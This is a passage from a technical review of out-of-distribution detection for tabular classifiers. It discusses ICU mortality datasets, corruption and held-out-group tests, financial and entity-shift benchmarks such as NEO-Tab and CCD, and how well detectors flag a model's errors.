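Ulmer and colleagues used two public databases. MIMIC-III covers one hospital in Boston, and eICU covers many hospitals across the United States. They kept adults who stayed in intensive care for at least 48 hours, which left 21,139 stays in MIMIC-III and 38,072 in eICU. About 13% of these patients died in hospital.

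They took 14 measurements from the first 48 hours, such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood glucose. For each, they calculated six statistics (minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of measurements) over seven time windows, which gives 14 × 6 × 7 = 588 columns. They standardized the columns and filled in missing values with the mean. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used newer versions of the databases, with similar measurements plus fixed facts such as age and sex.

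| | Ulmer and colleagues | Azizmalayeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | MIMIC-III, eICU | MIMIC-IV, eICU |
| Networks | Small feed-forward networks, ensembles, Bayesian networks | Multilayer perceptron, residual network, FT-Transformer |
| Scores that use the classifier | MSP, entropy, disagreement between several predictions | 17, including MSP, energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance |
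| Scores from a separate model | Autoencoder, probabilistic principal component analysis | 7, including an autoencoder and local outlier factor |
| Mortality AUROC on familiar patients | About 84 to 85 for most networks | 76 to 80 on MIMIC-IV, 86 to 89 on eICU |

The mortality AUROC in the last row measures how well the network ranks patients who died above those who survived, so it is not an error rate or an error AUROC. Neither study reports how well any score ranks wrong predictions above right ones.

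### One column multiplied by a thousand

To simulate data corruption, both studies picked a column at random and multiplied it by 10, 100 or 1,000 for every test patient, and Ulmer and colleagues also tried 10,000. They repeated this for 100 columns and averaged the results. The detector should score the corrupted copies as more unusual than the originals. Each patient appears in both original and corrupted form, so any difference in the scores comes from the corruption. Real faults can be this large. For example, recording glucose in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre multiplies the value by 18.

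Azizmalayeri and colleagues found these OOD AUROCs on eICU:

| Network | Score | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | MSP | 40.5 | 27.1 | 14.2 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Energy | 40.4 | 27.0 | 13.8 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Nearest-neighbour distance | 60.3 | 68.0 | 70.9 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Mahalanobis distance | 68.5 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| FT-Transformer | MSP | 50.9 | 55.8 | 71.3 |
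| FT-Transformer | Mahalanobis distance | 59.9 | 79.5 | 87.5 |
| None | Autoencoder error | 80.5 | 88.4 | 90.0 |

With the multilayer perceptron, MSP gets worse as the corruption gets more obvious. The theorem on ReLU networks predicts this overconfidence far from the data. Temperature scaling can't help on a two-class task, and its AUROC is 14.0. Ulmer and colleagues also saw AUROC fall below chance in most of their networks, including ordinary ensembles, whichever uncertainty measure they used.

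The same large internal values that make MSP unreliable improve the distance-based scores. Nearest-neighbour distance gains less than Mahalanobis distance on the multilayer perceptron, as expected if it discards the length of the internal vector. Results from ReAct, which caps unusually large values in the penultimate layer before computing the energy, also support this explanation. On the residual network at a factor of 1,000, plain energy has an AUROC of 18.5 and ReAct has 74.8.

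The transformer differs in that its MSP improves as the corruption grows. One probable reason is that the FT-Transformer normalizes its final internal vector before it computes the logits, which keeps |z| from growing without limit. The normalization doesn't remove overconfidence altogether. In a toy example with two features, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that the transformer's confidence fell in some directions away from the data and rose in others. Even at a factor of 1,000, its MSP performs much worse than its Mahalanobis score.

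An AUROC of 14.2 is informative, since reversing the ranking would give 85.8. But a hospital couldn't safely treat confident predictions as a sign of corrupted values, because the same reversal would lower the transformer's AUROC from 71.3 to 28.7 and flag the ordinary patients whose outcomes the network predicts most easily.

The detectors that do well on this test don't reach an AUROC of 100, perhaps partly because some of the "corrupted" values don't change. If the researchers multiplied the values after standardizing them, an average heart rate would be 0 and would stay 0 when multiplied by 1,000. So would every missing value they filled in with the mean. If a fifth of the rows stayed the same, a detector that caught every changed row would have an AUROC of 90.

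### Corruption without errors

A network can detect corrupted rows well even if it classifies patients poorly. One of Ulmer and colleagues' networks used Bayes by Backprop, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight. Its mortality AUROC on eICU was only 61.1, compared with 84.2 for an ordinary network, but it was one of the few that detected the corrupted rows. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its predictions varied because it underfit. An ensemble whose members they had pushed towards different solutions also detected the corrupted rows well, and its mortality AUROC was 83.2.

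Neither study reports how often the corruption made predictions wrong, and this can vary greatly between columns. In Ulmer and colleagues' eICU sample, 12.5% of patients died. If multiplying a column pushes every prediction firmly towards survival, the network is wrong about the 12.5% who died, which may be little worse than before the corruption. If it pushes every prediction firmly towards death, the network is wrong about the 87.5% who survived. MSP is equally high in both cases and can have the same low OOD AUROC, but failing to flag the corrupted records is far more harmful in the second.

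A third case is a column that the network ignores. Corrupting it changes no predictions, but an autoencoder will still flag the row if it reconstructs that column badly. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* points out that standard tabular detectors examine only the inputs, so they can't distinguish a change in a variable that matters for the prediction from a change in one that doesn't. Both hospital studies had the labels needed to measure this difference, since each corrupted copy of a record has the same outcome as its original.

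### Patients left out of training

A subtler test excludes a group of patients from training and then treats them as OOD. *OOD Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) offers guidelines for evaluating detectors on medical tables. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained on one group, such as patients over 70, and used all other patients in the same database as the OOD group. The table gives OOD AUROCs. Local outlier factor, in the last column, compares the density of the data around a row with the density around its neighbours.

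| Familiar group | MSP, multilayer perceptron | Mahalanobis, multilayer perceptron | MSP, transformer | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70, eICU | 46.3 | 51.7 | 48.1 | 49.5 |
| Over 70, MIMIC-IV | 52.4 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 55.3 |
| Caucasian, eICU | 47.1 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| African American, eICU | 56.8 | 45.4 | 55.4 | 50.2 |
| Women, eICU | 52.2 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.1 |
| Women, MIMIC-IV | 47.1 | 51.5 | 46.4 | 50.6 |
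| Same-day surgical admissions, MIMIC-IV | 57.2 | 60.8 | 62.6 | 60.5 |
| Cardiac and vascular unit, MIMIC-IV | 66.0 | 68.0 | 77.6 | 73.5 |

The results for age, ethnicity and sex are close to chance. Detection is better when the familiar patients all come from one kind of hospital unit, where they probably share a narrower range of conditions and treatments. In that row, MSP may reflect patients' risk of death rather than whether they come from another unit. If patients in the cardiac unit have a lower risk of death, the network's predictions will be more confident for them than for sicker patients from other units.

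A hospital that knows its training data contain only patients over 70 can identify younger patients by their recorded age, without a detector. The detector would be useful for groups absent from the training data that nobody thought to check for, but these tests suggest it would often miss them.

Ulmer and colleagues ran similar tests and counted how many of the 588 columns differed significantly, at the 1% level, between each excluded group and the other patients. In a sample this large, a significant difference can be tiny. With about 14,800 training stays split almost evenly by sex, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations is significant. A single normally distributed column that differs by that much separates the groups with an AUROC of only about 51. This makes it less surprising that detectors couldn't tell men from women, even though the two groups differed significantly on about 30%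 of the columns.

### When the foreign patients are easier to predict

Ulmer and colleagues also measured the AUROC of mortality predictions for the excluded groups. These are the values for most of their neural networks on some of the MIMIC-III groups. The same kinds of networks scored about 85 on the whole MIMIC-III test set.

| Excluded group | Size relative to the training set | Columns that differ | Mortality AUROC within the group |
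|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 14.6% | 69.9% | 34–36 |
| Emergency and urgent admissions | 86.6% | 59.4% | 74–75 |
| Acute or unspecified kidney failure | 20.2% | 57.1% | 78 |
| Thyroid disorders | 8.2% | 39.1% | 81 |
| Black patients | 9.5% | 50.5% | 84–85 |
| Elective (planned) admissions | 13.4% | 64.5% | 88 |

Newborns were the only group that the detectors recognized as foreign, and also the group on which the networks failed completely. The networks tended to give higher risks to the babies who survived than to those who died. A heart rate of 140 is normal in a newborn but alarming in an adult at rest, so a model trained on adults might misjudge a newborn's risk. Rejecting the foreign rows would make sense in this case.

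Elective admissions are the opposite case. Although nearly two-thirds of the columns differed, the networks ranked these patients' risks slightly better than those of the general population. The classifier-based scores were especially bad at flagging elective patients. Their OOD AUROCs were far below 50, which means the networks were more confident about these patients than about familiar ones. Ulmer and colleagues count this as a spectacular failure, but for error detection the confidence may have been justified, because patients admitted for planned treatment may well be less likely to die.

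Suppose a network trained on emergency patients sees 870 more of them and 130 elective patients, and predicts survival for everyone. If 15% of the emergency patients and 3% of the elective ones die, it makes about 131 errors in the first group and 4 in the second. A perfect OOD detector flags the 130 elective patients and catches 4 errors. Flagging 130 patients at random would catch about 17. (The death rates are invented. Ulmer and colleagues don't report them by group.)

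The detectors were barely better than guessing at recognizing emergency admissions, and the networks predicted mortality worse for these patients than for others. Ulmer and colleagues warn that in such a situation a model would make poor predictions with high confidence, and that doctors might treat several patients before noticing.

That danger is real, but this experiment doesn't isolate it. Emergency admissions make up 86.6% of the training data, so removing them leaves about 2,000 stays to train on, and the lower AUROC may come from having fewer examples. Emergency outcomes may also be harder for any model to predict. It would be fairer to train a second network on an equally small sample that included emergency patients, then test both networks on the same emergency cases. On eICU, the difference between the two kinds of admission is reversed, with a mortality AUROC of about 79 for excluded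 elective patients and 82 for excluded emergency patients.

The networks ranked Black patients' risks about as well as everyone else's, so a perfect OOD detector would have withheld usable predictions from every Black patient. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how prediction quality changes with distance from the development data before deciding whom to flag. If quality drops sharply, the paper recommends flagging unfamiliar patients. If it stays stable, the paper treats this as a sign that the model has learned something general, but advises confirming it on several outside populations.

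### Patients from another database

In the third kind of test, a network learns from one database and the other database serves as the foreign set. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used only the variables available in both. These are the OOD AUROCs:

| Network | Score | eICU familiar, MIMIC-IV foreign | MIMIC-IV familiar, eICU foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | MSP | 51.2 | 13.4 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Mahalanobis distance | 84.3 | 98.9 |
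| Residual network | MSP | 63.6 | 19.5 |
| Residual network | Mahalanobis distance | 96.9 | 99.7 |
| FT-Transformer | MSP | 74.3 | 66.1 |
| FT-Transformer | Mahalanobis distance | 84.1 | 94.2 |
| None | Local outlier factor | 96.5 | 99.2 |

Several distance-based and density-based scores separate the databases almost perfectly, particularly when the familiar patients come from the single Boston hospital. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that detecting such distant patients appears to be a solved problem. When MIMIC-IV is the familiar database, MSP on the multilayer perceptron again tends to be higher for unfamiliar patients than for familiar ones.

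Some of this separation may reflect how measurements were taken and recorded more than differences between the patients. In Ulmer and colleagues' version of the test, 98 of the 588 columns count how many times a measurement was recorded. If one database stores the heart rate every five minutes and the other every hour, those columns reveal which database a patient came from, regardless of the patient's condition. More frequent readings also tend to widen the gap between the minimum and maximum. The blood pressures may not be comparable either, because the eICU columns contain "invasive" readings, from a catheter in an artery, while the matching MIMIC columns are labelled only as blood pressure.

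Neither study measures how much such differences contribute to the near-perfect scores. Ulmer and colleagues found that the two databases barely overlapped in a two-dimensional plot, but the plot would look the same whether the cause was medical or clerical. Researchers could check by repeating the test without the counts, or by holding out hospitals within eICU, where all the records share a format. Spathis and Hyland (2022) left out one eICU hospital at a time to look for unusual hospitals. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' results within eICU were mostly near chance, which is compatible with recording differences playing a large part in the near-perfect scores.

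Recording differences still matter if they disturb the predictions, but Ulmer and colleagues found little sign of this in the ranking of patients. Whichever database they were trained on, most of the networks had a mortality AUROC of 87 on the other one, compared with about 85 on their own. The autoencoder correctly identified these patients as coming from elsewhere, but the networks could still rank them by risk. Rejecting every patient flagged as foreign would not have improved the mortality AUROC among those who remained.

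This doesn't prove that the networks made no extra errors, because the mortality AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked and doesn't change if a shift affects all their predictions equally. For example, if the new hospital's recording habits add 2 to every patient's predicted log-odds of death, a patient whose risk would have been correctly predicted as 20% gets a predicted risk of 65%. With a threshold of 50%, the network then predicts death instead of survival for such patients, which is usually wrong.

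*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from three Dutch hospitals. It used XGBoost, not a neural network, to predict which patients would die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. A model from one teaching hospital, OLVG, ranked an academic hospital's heart-surgery patients almost as well as the academic hospital's own model did, with AUROCs of 75.6 and 77.3 respectively. But the OLVG model predicted an average risk of 8.5% for these patients, and only 2.2% of them died or returned within that time. If the hospital intervened whenever the predicted risk exceeded 5%, there would be many false alarms despite the similar ranking performance.

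### Prediction quality at high scores

Dam and colleagues also come closer than either controlled study to checking whether a high OOD score goes with poor predictions. They trained autoencoders on the hospitals' data and grouped patients by reconstruction error, which served as the OOD score. As the score rose, the academic hospital's own model predicted less well, while the other hospitals' models performed at a lower but fairly stable level. All the models did worse on patients above the 99th percentile of the score.

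Heart-surgery patients may explain much of the gradual decline. The academic hospital's model had an AUROC of 77.3 for them and 68.1 for everyone else. If they were more common at low scores, overall performance would fall as the score rose, even without a decline within either group. When Dam and colleagues excluded these patients, the models from different hospitals performed about equally well across the scores.

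The drop above the 99th percentile is based on few patients. One percent of the academic hospital's 15,328 patients is about 153, and at the average rate of 5.9%, about nine of them would have died or returned. The actual number may be higher, because patients with extreme values are often sicker.

In their study of external validation, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues used an autoencoder in the same way, on patients in the Netherlands who had received a new heart valve through a catheter. The prediction model's performance varied substantially between groups that were more or less similar to the development data. In some settings the model did poorly overall but as well as expected for certain groups, and in others its average performance was acceptable even though its predictions for one group were poor. In *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026)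 reports that predictions got worse for OOD patients in two further applications, comparing the quality of intensive-care units and predicting falls.

These studies support using OOD scores to find groups of patients for whom a model needs checking. They give weaker support for using the scores to reject individual predictions, because familiar patients are more numerous and so can still account for most errors.

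### From intensive care to other tables

Azizmalayeri and colleagues caution against applying their findings to health tables that differ from theirs. The finding most likely to hold for other tables is that networks are overconfident on extreme values, because this results from the ReLU architecture rather than from anything specific to medical data. How often it matters depends on how many of a table's columns can take extreme values.

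The near-perfect separation of two databases is less likely to carry over to other fields. Intensive-care tables contain hundreds of related statistics from monitors and laboratories, which give a detector many small clues to a patient's origin. A lender's table with ten columns provides fewer clues, although data from a partner bank that records income differently could still be easy to recognize. Results for excluded groups depend on how the groups differ, and results for the same label can vary even within medicine, as they did for elective admissions in MIMIC-III and eICU.

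The evidence is also narrow despite the number of experiments. Both controlled studies use eICU and predict a rare outcome with two classes, and Cinà is an author of both. Their agreement that MSP is weak helps confirm how such networks behave on this kind of record, but it is little evidence about tables with many classes or mostly categorical columns.

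## Tests with unseen classes and unseen entities

The foreign patients in the intensive-care studies still either died or survived, so the network could be right about any of them. A design borrowed from the image benchmarks makes a correct prediction impossible. The researcher takes a table with several classes, deletes all rows of one class from the training data, and uses the deleted rows as the OOD group in the test. The network can't predict a class that was missing from its training data, so every deleted row that the detector finds is also an error.

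### A hidden class among financial disputes

In *DNN-GDITD*, Chudasama, Surisetty and colleagues (2024) hid one class in each of four datasets. One is a table of 143,670 financial disputes with 943 columns. The researchers, who work at Mastercard, generated it from real fraud data. Of its three classes, they hid legitimate disputes and kept first-party fraud (the customer is the fraudster) and third-party fraud (somebody else is). The other datasets contain gas-sensor readings, measurements of electric motors, and images of handwritten digits, whose pixels serve as columns.

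Their method, also called DNN-GDITD, trains the network to gather the internal vectors of each known class i into a sphere with centre μ_i and radius σ_i. Each row then gets one score per class,

$$\zeta_i(x) = \sigma_i - \left(\frac{\lVert f(x)-\mu_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + d\,\log\sigma_i\right),$$

where f(x) is the row's internal vector and d is the number of entries in it. A negative score means that the row lies outside that class's sphere. If all the scores are negative, the method labels the row OOD. Otherwise it predicts the class with the highest score.

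These are the OOD AUROCs, along with the accuracy of an ordinary softmax network on the classes it knows:

| Dataset | Known classes | Accuracy on known classes | MSP | Mahalanobis distance | DNN-GDITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial disputes | 2 | 99.5% | 48.4 | 78.1 | 91.5 |
| Gas sensors | 5 | 99.7% | 60.2 | 92.8 | 97.6 |
| Electric motors | 10 | 99.7% | 23.5 | 78.9 | 83.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 9 | 97.8% | 80.1 | 81.1 | 93.2 |

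The network rarely misclassifies the known classes, so detecting the hidden class is nearly the same as detecting the network's errors. With 1,000 frauds and 1,000 legitimate disputes, the network would make 1,000 errors on the hidden class and about six on the others. MSP's OOD AUROC of 48.4 therefore shows that it finds this network's errors no better than chance. On the motor data, MSP does worse than chance because the network is usually more confident about the hidden class than about the known ones.

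The financial result is hard to apply because the hidden class was legitimate disputes, which are 46% of the table, and no bank would train a fraud model without them. Hiding first-party fraud, which is 8% of the rows, would better imitate a new fraud scheme, but Chudasama and colleagues don't report that test. The rows are also synthetic, made with a version of SMOTE, which creates new rows between similar real ones. This may have made the classes easier to separate than they are in real disputes.

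Chudasama and colleagues were mainly interested in rare classes, which a detector might confuse with unseen ones. They removed samples from one known class in each dataset, in some runs leaving only a tenth of them, and write that this made the other methods drastically worse at OOD detection. The effect on AUROC was milder and less consistent. For Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC fell from 78.9 to 71.0 on the motor data but rose slightly on the gas sensor data, from 92.8 to 93.2.

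### High earners as the foreign class

The two classes of the Adult census table are people who earn more than $50,000 a year and people who don't. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a model on one class, treated the other as OOD, and then swapped the classes. Training on only one class leaves nothing to classify, so this test has no classifier that could make errors.

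The model is a probabilistic circuit, which builds the joint probability of all the columns from sums and products of simpler distributions. The detector averages the probabilities at many points inside the circuit over a batch of test rows, and compares these averages with the ones the circuit expects for familiar data. It flags the whole batch if the difference is too large. Bhumika K and colleagues set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Averaged over Adult and four other tables, the results were:

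| Rows in the batch | Foreign batches flagged | Familiar batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 8.6% |

With a single row, the detector can't distinguish the classes. The best alternative flagged 11.9% of single foreign rows and 5.0% of familiar ones. Single images of handwritten digits were easier, and the circuit's detector flagged 41.9% of the foreign ones even at a resolution of 7 × 7 pixels.

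Batches are easier to tell apart than individuals because averaging reduces the noise that hides small differences. Suppose high earners are on average 0.3 standard deviations older than low earners. One person's age gives almost no information about their group. But the average age of 100 people has a standard error of only 0.1 standard deviations, so the same difference is three standard errors.

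The figure for batches of ten is uncertain. Bhumika K and colleagues report 36.9% for what appears to be the same detector in a separate comparison of which points inside the circuit to use, and their results for Adult include both 96.8% and 10.4%. But the single-row results are low in every comparison, and they matter more for error detection. A bank could use a batch test to learn that this month's applicants differ from last year's, but not to decide which applications a loan officer should read.

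### When a hidden class resembles deployment

Whether something new is also a new class depends on the labels the model predicts. If a fraud model predicts the type of fraud, a new scheme is a new class, and the model is certain to mislabel it. If the model only separates fraud from legitimate payments, the new scheme still belongs to the fraud class, and the model may well classify it correctly.

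A loan-default model usually has only two outcomes, and a new kind of borrower will still repay or default. A bank could add an outcome such as "restructured", but most foreign rows will have one of the model's existing labels. Two-class tables like this are common. In *CCD*, Zhangkai Wu and colleagues looked for tables suited to a held-out-class test and found that only 25 of the 142 tasks in BeyondArena, a large collection, had three or more classes.

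Outlier benchmarks are much larger than these tests, but they don't involve a classifier's errors at all. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MACRODATA*, assembled 2,446 datasets, most of them from a pool of 627 million tables collected from GitHub and the web. Detectors train on half of the ordinary rows. The test set contains the other half and the outliers, which come from three sources:

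| Part of the benchmark | Datasets | Rows that count as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| OddBench | 790 | Rows with a label such as "fraud", "failure" or "attack" |
| OvRBench | 856 | A sample of the rows outside the table's largest class |
| SynBench | 800 | Artificial rows that break the pattern of the other artificial rows |

A fraud classifier can be right about a row labeled "fraud". If it caught every fraud in a table, a detector that flagged exactly those rows would find none of the classifier's errors but would still earn a perfect score on OddBench. On a loan table where 10% of borrowers default, OvRBench would count the defaulters as outliers. A detector's score would then measure how well it predicts default without having seen any defaulters. A classifier trained on both groups should predict default better, and Ding and colleagues find that supervised methods significantly outperform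 unsupervised ones on their benchmarks.

The choice of outliers also affects which detector performs best. Ding and colleagues argue that the outliers in an older benchmark of 57 datasets mostly stand out in many columns at once, like random noise, which suits simple nearest-neighbour distances. On the new benchmark, OutFormer, a network pretrained on artificial outlier problems, had the best average rank. Some of the same researchers introduced OutFormer in Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026), *From Zero to Hero*.

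### The same merchant in training and test

Many tables contain several rows about the same patient, customer or merchant. Wu and colleagues call whatever a group of rows belongs to an "entity", which can also be a block of time. Rows from the same entity tend to resemble each other. For example, a merchant's payments share a location, a price range and a type of customer.

The usual random split assigns rows to the training and test sets regardless of which entity they belong to. Suppose each merchant has ten payments and 80% of all payments go into the training set. A test payment comes from an unseen merchant only if the merchant's other nine payments also land in the test set. The chance of that is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million, whereas a payment company gets new merchants all the time.

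Wu and colleagues want a detector to accept a row from a new entity if its class is known, which they treat as a covariate shift, and to reject it if its class is new. The intensive-care studies instead wanted detectors to flag patients from unfamiliar groups, so a detector that does well in those studies could fail Wu and colleagues' test by rejecting rows of a known class because their entity is new.

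They tested eight detectors on six BeyondArena tasks, using TabPFN with labelled training rows as its context. They kept the unknown-class rows the same and changed only the known-class test rows, which came either from entities in the context or from new ones. Every detector's AUROC fell with new entities. The drop ranged from 5.2 points for isolation forest, which measures how easily random cuts separate a row from the others, to 15.8 points for Mahalanobis distance in TabPFN's internal representation. The ranking of the detectors also changed.

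### Fourteen tables with new entities

For a larger test, Wu and colleagues built NEO-Tab, a benchmark of 14 tables that includes those six tasks. Each table has at least three classes and either a column that identifies entities or a split by time. The tables fit within TabPFN's limits, with at most 500 columns and fewer than ten known classes. The hidden class is the smallest one with at least 30 rows. All test rows, from both known and unknown classes, come from entities absent from the context.

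Without that last condition, a detector might respond to a difference in entities instead of the difference in class. On the six BeyondArena tasks, between 62% and 92% of the unknown-class rows belong to entities that also appear in the training data, and a test could end up comparing those rows with known-class rows from new entities.

These are the OOD AUROCs of some of the detectors with TabPFN v2, averaged over the 14 tables, and the lowest AUROC on any one table:

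| Detector | Random split | New entities | Worst table, new entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.6 | 56.6 | 13.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance in the columns | 78.6 | 74.2 | 48.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance in TabPFN's representation | 83.8 | 67.5 | 18.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance in TabPFN's representation | 85.6 | 73.6 | 50.6 |
| OutFormer | 74.8 | 68.2 | 46.4 |
| ECOD | 62.5 | 63.1 | 40.2 |
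| CCD, the method of Wu and colleagues | 86.5 | 81.8 | 48.8 |

With a random split, distances in TabPFN's representation work clearly better than distances in the raw columns, but this advantage disappears with new entities. ECOD, which measures how extreme each column's value is, scores slightly higher with new entities, although it is weak in both tests. OutFormer, which leads the outlier benchmark, falls behind a plain nearest-neighbour distance.

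The loss is larger for models that predict from context than for models trained on the dataset. In a comparison that changed only the source of the known-class rows, MSP lost 8.5 to 9.2 AUROC points with three tabular foundation models, 5.1 with CatBoost, a decision-tree model, and 2.1 with TabM, a neural network. The results in the table may therefore overstate how badly MSP would do with a small network that a bank trains itself.

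### Why confidence fades with distance

To explain this difference, Wu and colleagues use a simplified model of how a network predicts from context. Each context row votes for its own label, and its vote counts for less the farther it is from the test row. A prior belief about how common the classes are supplies some extra votes. The probability of class y for a row x is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\,\pi_y + \sum_i \beta(\lVert x-x_i\rVert)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i=y]}{\alpha + \sum_i \beta(\lVert x-x_i\rVert)},$$

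where π_y is the prior probability of the class, α is the strength of the prior, and β is the weight of a vote, which shrinks towards zero with distance.

In an example with three classes, equal prior probabilities and α = 1, nine context rows of one class lie right next to the test row. Each vote then has a weight of about 1, and the probability of that class is (1/3 + 9)/10, or 93%. If the test row is so far away that the nine votes add up to only 0.1, the probability falls to (1/3 + 0.1)/1.1, or 39%. Farther out, it approaches the prior, 33%. ReLU networks, by contrast, become more confident far from the data.

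The formula doesn't include the test row's true class. A familiar product from a new merchant and a product of an unknown type get about the same low confidence if both are far from the context, so MSP can't separate them.

The formula also implies that if 90% of borrowers repay and the prior reflects this, confidence far from the context settles at 90%, not 50%. MSP would then rate a very unusual applicant as fairly safe. That would be reasonable only if unusual applicants repaid about as often as everyone else.

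### Tables where confidence falls below chance

MSP should have an AUROC of about 50 if new entities and unknown classes are equally unfamiliar, but on four of the 14 tables its AUROC is between 13 and 24. One of these tables, gesture phase, records people's hand movements. TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures by people in the context, 0.51 for known gestures by new people, and 0.76 for the unknown gesture. MSP therefore flags the known gestures of new people before the unknown gesture, and its AUROC is 17.7. A distance in the columns has an AUROC of 86.7 on the same table.

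On the other three tables, rows farther from the context got higher confidence. The voting model doesn't explain this. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network which learns to separate the known classes may discard the features that would reveal an unknown one. The same thing may have happened in the image network that confidently classified dogs as trucks.

### How CCD combines the scores

CCD, short for Context-Calibrated Detection, takes advantage of the fact that an entity is new to TabPFN whenever its rows are missing from the context. An engineer can therefore create new entities by removing old ones. The method has six steps:

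1. Divide the entities in the context into at most five groups. Remove one group, score its rows using the remaining context, and repeat for the other groups. Then do the same with random sets of rows, which mostly leaves each entity partly in the context.
2. Use the scores of the removed entities as a reference. A new row's score becomes its percentile in this reference, and then the matching value on a standard bell curve. The 84th percentile becomes about 1, and the 98th about 2.
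3. Compute three distances for each row: the average distance to the ten nearest context rows in the columns, the same distance using only the directions that separate the known classes, and the Mahalanobis distance in TabPFN's representation.
4. Give each distance a weight based on S, the chance that a removed-entity row scores higher than a familiar one. The weight is proportional to 1 − 2|S − ½|, so a distance with S = 0.5 counts five times as much as one with S = 0.9. Add up the weighted distances and rescale the sum to get a single value v.
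5. Convert TabPFN's confidence to the same scale, with low confidence as suspect, to get a value u. Its weight a is the share of removed-entity rows for which the confidence still exceeds 0.9.
6. Calculate the final score, (v + au)/(1 + a).

Suppose a payment is far from the context, with v = 1.5, but TabPFN is confident about it, with u = −1. If confidence usually drops sharply for new merchants, a might be 0.2, and the final score is (1.5 − 0.2)/1.2, or about 1.1. If confidence usually stays high, a might be 0.8, and the score is about 0.4. The distance always gets at least as much weight as the confidence.

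Converting one score to percentiles doesn't change the order of the rows, so this calibration can't improve the AUROC of any single score. CCD's gain has to come from combining scores. Wu and colleagues found that the mean AUROC fell by 3.3 points when they removed the confidence, 2.4 when they removed the distance along class-separating directions, and 1.4 when they removed the distance in TabPFN's representation. Giving the three distances equal weights lowered it by only 0.7 points. They didn't test a version that uses familiar entities as the reference, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on removing entities.

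On the four tables where MSP fell below chance, CCD scored between 77.4 and 87.4. But it was best on only four of the 14 tables, and on its worst table it was no better than chance. Its average FPR95 was 50.3%, lower than MSP's 68.1% but still high for practical use.

The evidence comes from a preprint that omits its proofs, and the researchers tested their own method on their own benchmark. They reserved separate entities for the final evaluation, but these came from the same tables they had used to design the method. CCD scored 6.9 points higher than an outlier-detection version of TabPFN, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.173). When the researchers hid the second-smallest class instead of the smallest, CCD's AUROC was only 68.9, compared with 64.1 for a tuned nearest-neighbour distance. Across 69 combinations of table and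 hidden class, CCD scored an average of 5.8 points higher than that distance.

CCD also assumes that new entities come from the same population as the old ones. Removing local merchants from the context is a good guide to how the next local merchant will score, but a poorer one if the payment company expands into another country.

### Errors on the known classes of new entities

NEO-Tab treats every known-class row as one to accept, even if the model misclassifies it. This matters more here than on the table of financial disputes, because a model can easily make mistakes about new entities. On the gesture table, TabPFN's median confidence for known gestures by new people was 0.51. If that confidence is roughly accurate, many of those predictions are wrong, and flagging them would help error detection even though it would lower the OOD AUROC.

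Suppose 1,000 rows come from new entities, 900 of known classes and 100 of an unknown class. If the model gets 360 of the 900 wrong, it makes 460 errors in total, because it also gets all 100 rows of the unknown class wrong. A perfect detector of unknown classes would catch only those 100, or 22% of the errors.

MSP could fail to find the unknown class here and still find errors. Suppose 60% of the known rows are classified correctly and 40% are misclassified, and MSP ranks a misclassified known row above a correct one 80% of the time. Suppose it ranks an unknown-class row above a correct one only 25% of the time, and above a misclassified known row only 6.5% of the time. The OOD AUROC is then 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 6.5 = 17.6, almost the same as on the gesture table. But with 360 misclassified known rows and 100 unknown-class rows, the error AUROC is (360 × 80 + 100 × 25)/460, or about 68. These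 error rates and rankings are invented because Wu and colleagues don't report how often each score ranks wrong predictions above right ones. They could have calculated this from the same experiments, since they had the true class of every test row.

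## Shifts observed over time and between institutions in credit and health data

*CCD* sets which class is unknown and which entities are new in its NEO-Tab benchmark. After a bank trains its network, however, its applicants, the economy and its data suppliers can all change at once, in ways the bank can't choose. An OOD score helps only if the resulting errors fall on rows whose features look unusual.

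### The same applicants after a recession

A bank's network might give each of 1,000 applicants with the same income and debts a 5% chance of default and predict that they will all repay. In a normal year 50 of them default, so the network makes 50 errors. If another 1,000 people with the same recorded features apply during a recession and 150 default, the network makes three times as many errors.

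Every score that depends only on the row and the unchanged network stays the same, including the MSP score (0.05 in both years), the energy, the distances and the autoencoder error. If the overall mix of applicants also stays the same, a month's scores have the same distribution as before, so comparing batches won't reveal the change. A bank that wants to abstain whenever the chance of error exceeds 10% should now send all these applicants to a loan officer, but the network's estimate of that chance is still 5%.

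Whether the ranking stays correct depends on which applicants the recession affects. Suppose half the applicants are factory workers, who default at 5%, and half are civil servants, who default at 10%. MSP ranks the civil servants as more likely to be misclassified and has an error AUROC of 59. If the recession raises the factory workers' default rate to 25% and leaves the civil servants' at 10%, the same ranking has an error AUROC of 37, which is worse than chance. If the recession instead multiplied everyone's odds of default by the same factor, the ranking would still be correct as long as nobody's probability of default rose above one half.

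### Error rates in the TableShift tasks

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) measured how much worse models do on real populations left out of training. The benchmark has 15 two-class tasks from finance, health, education and public policy. The study tested 19 methods, including boosted trees, ordinary neural networks and methods designed to withstand shift.

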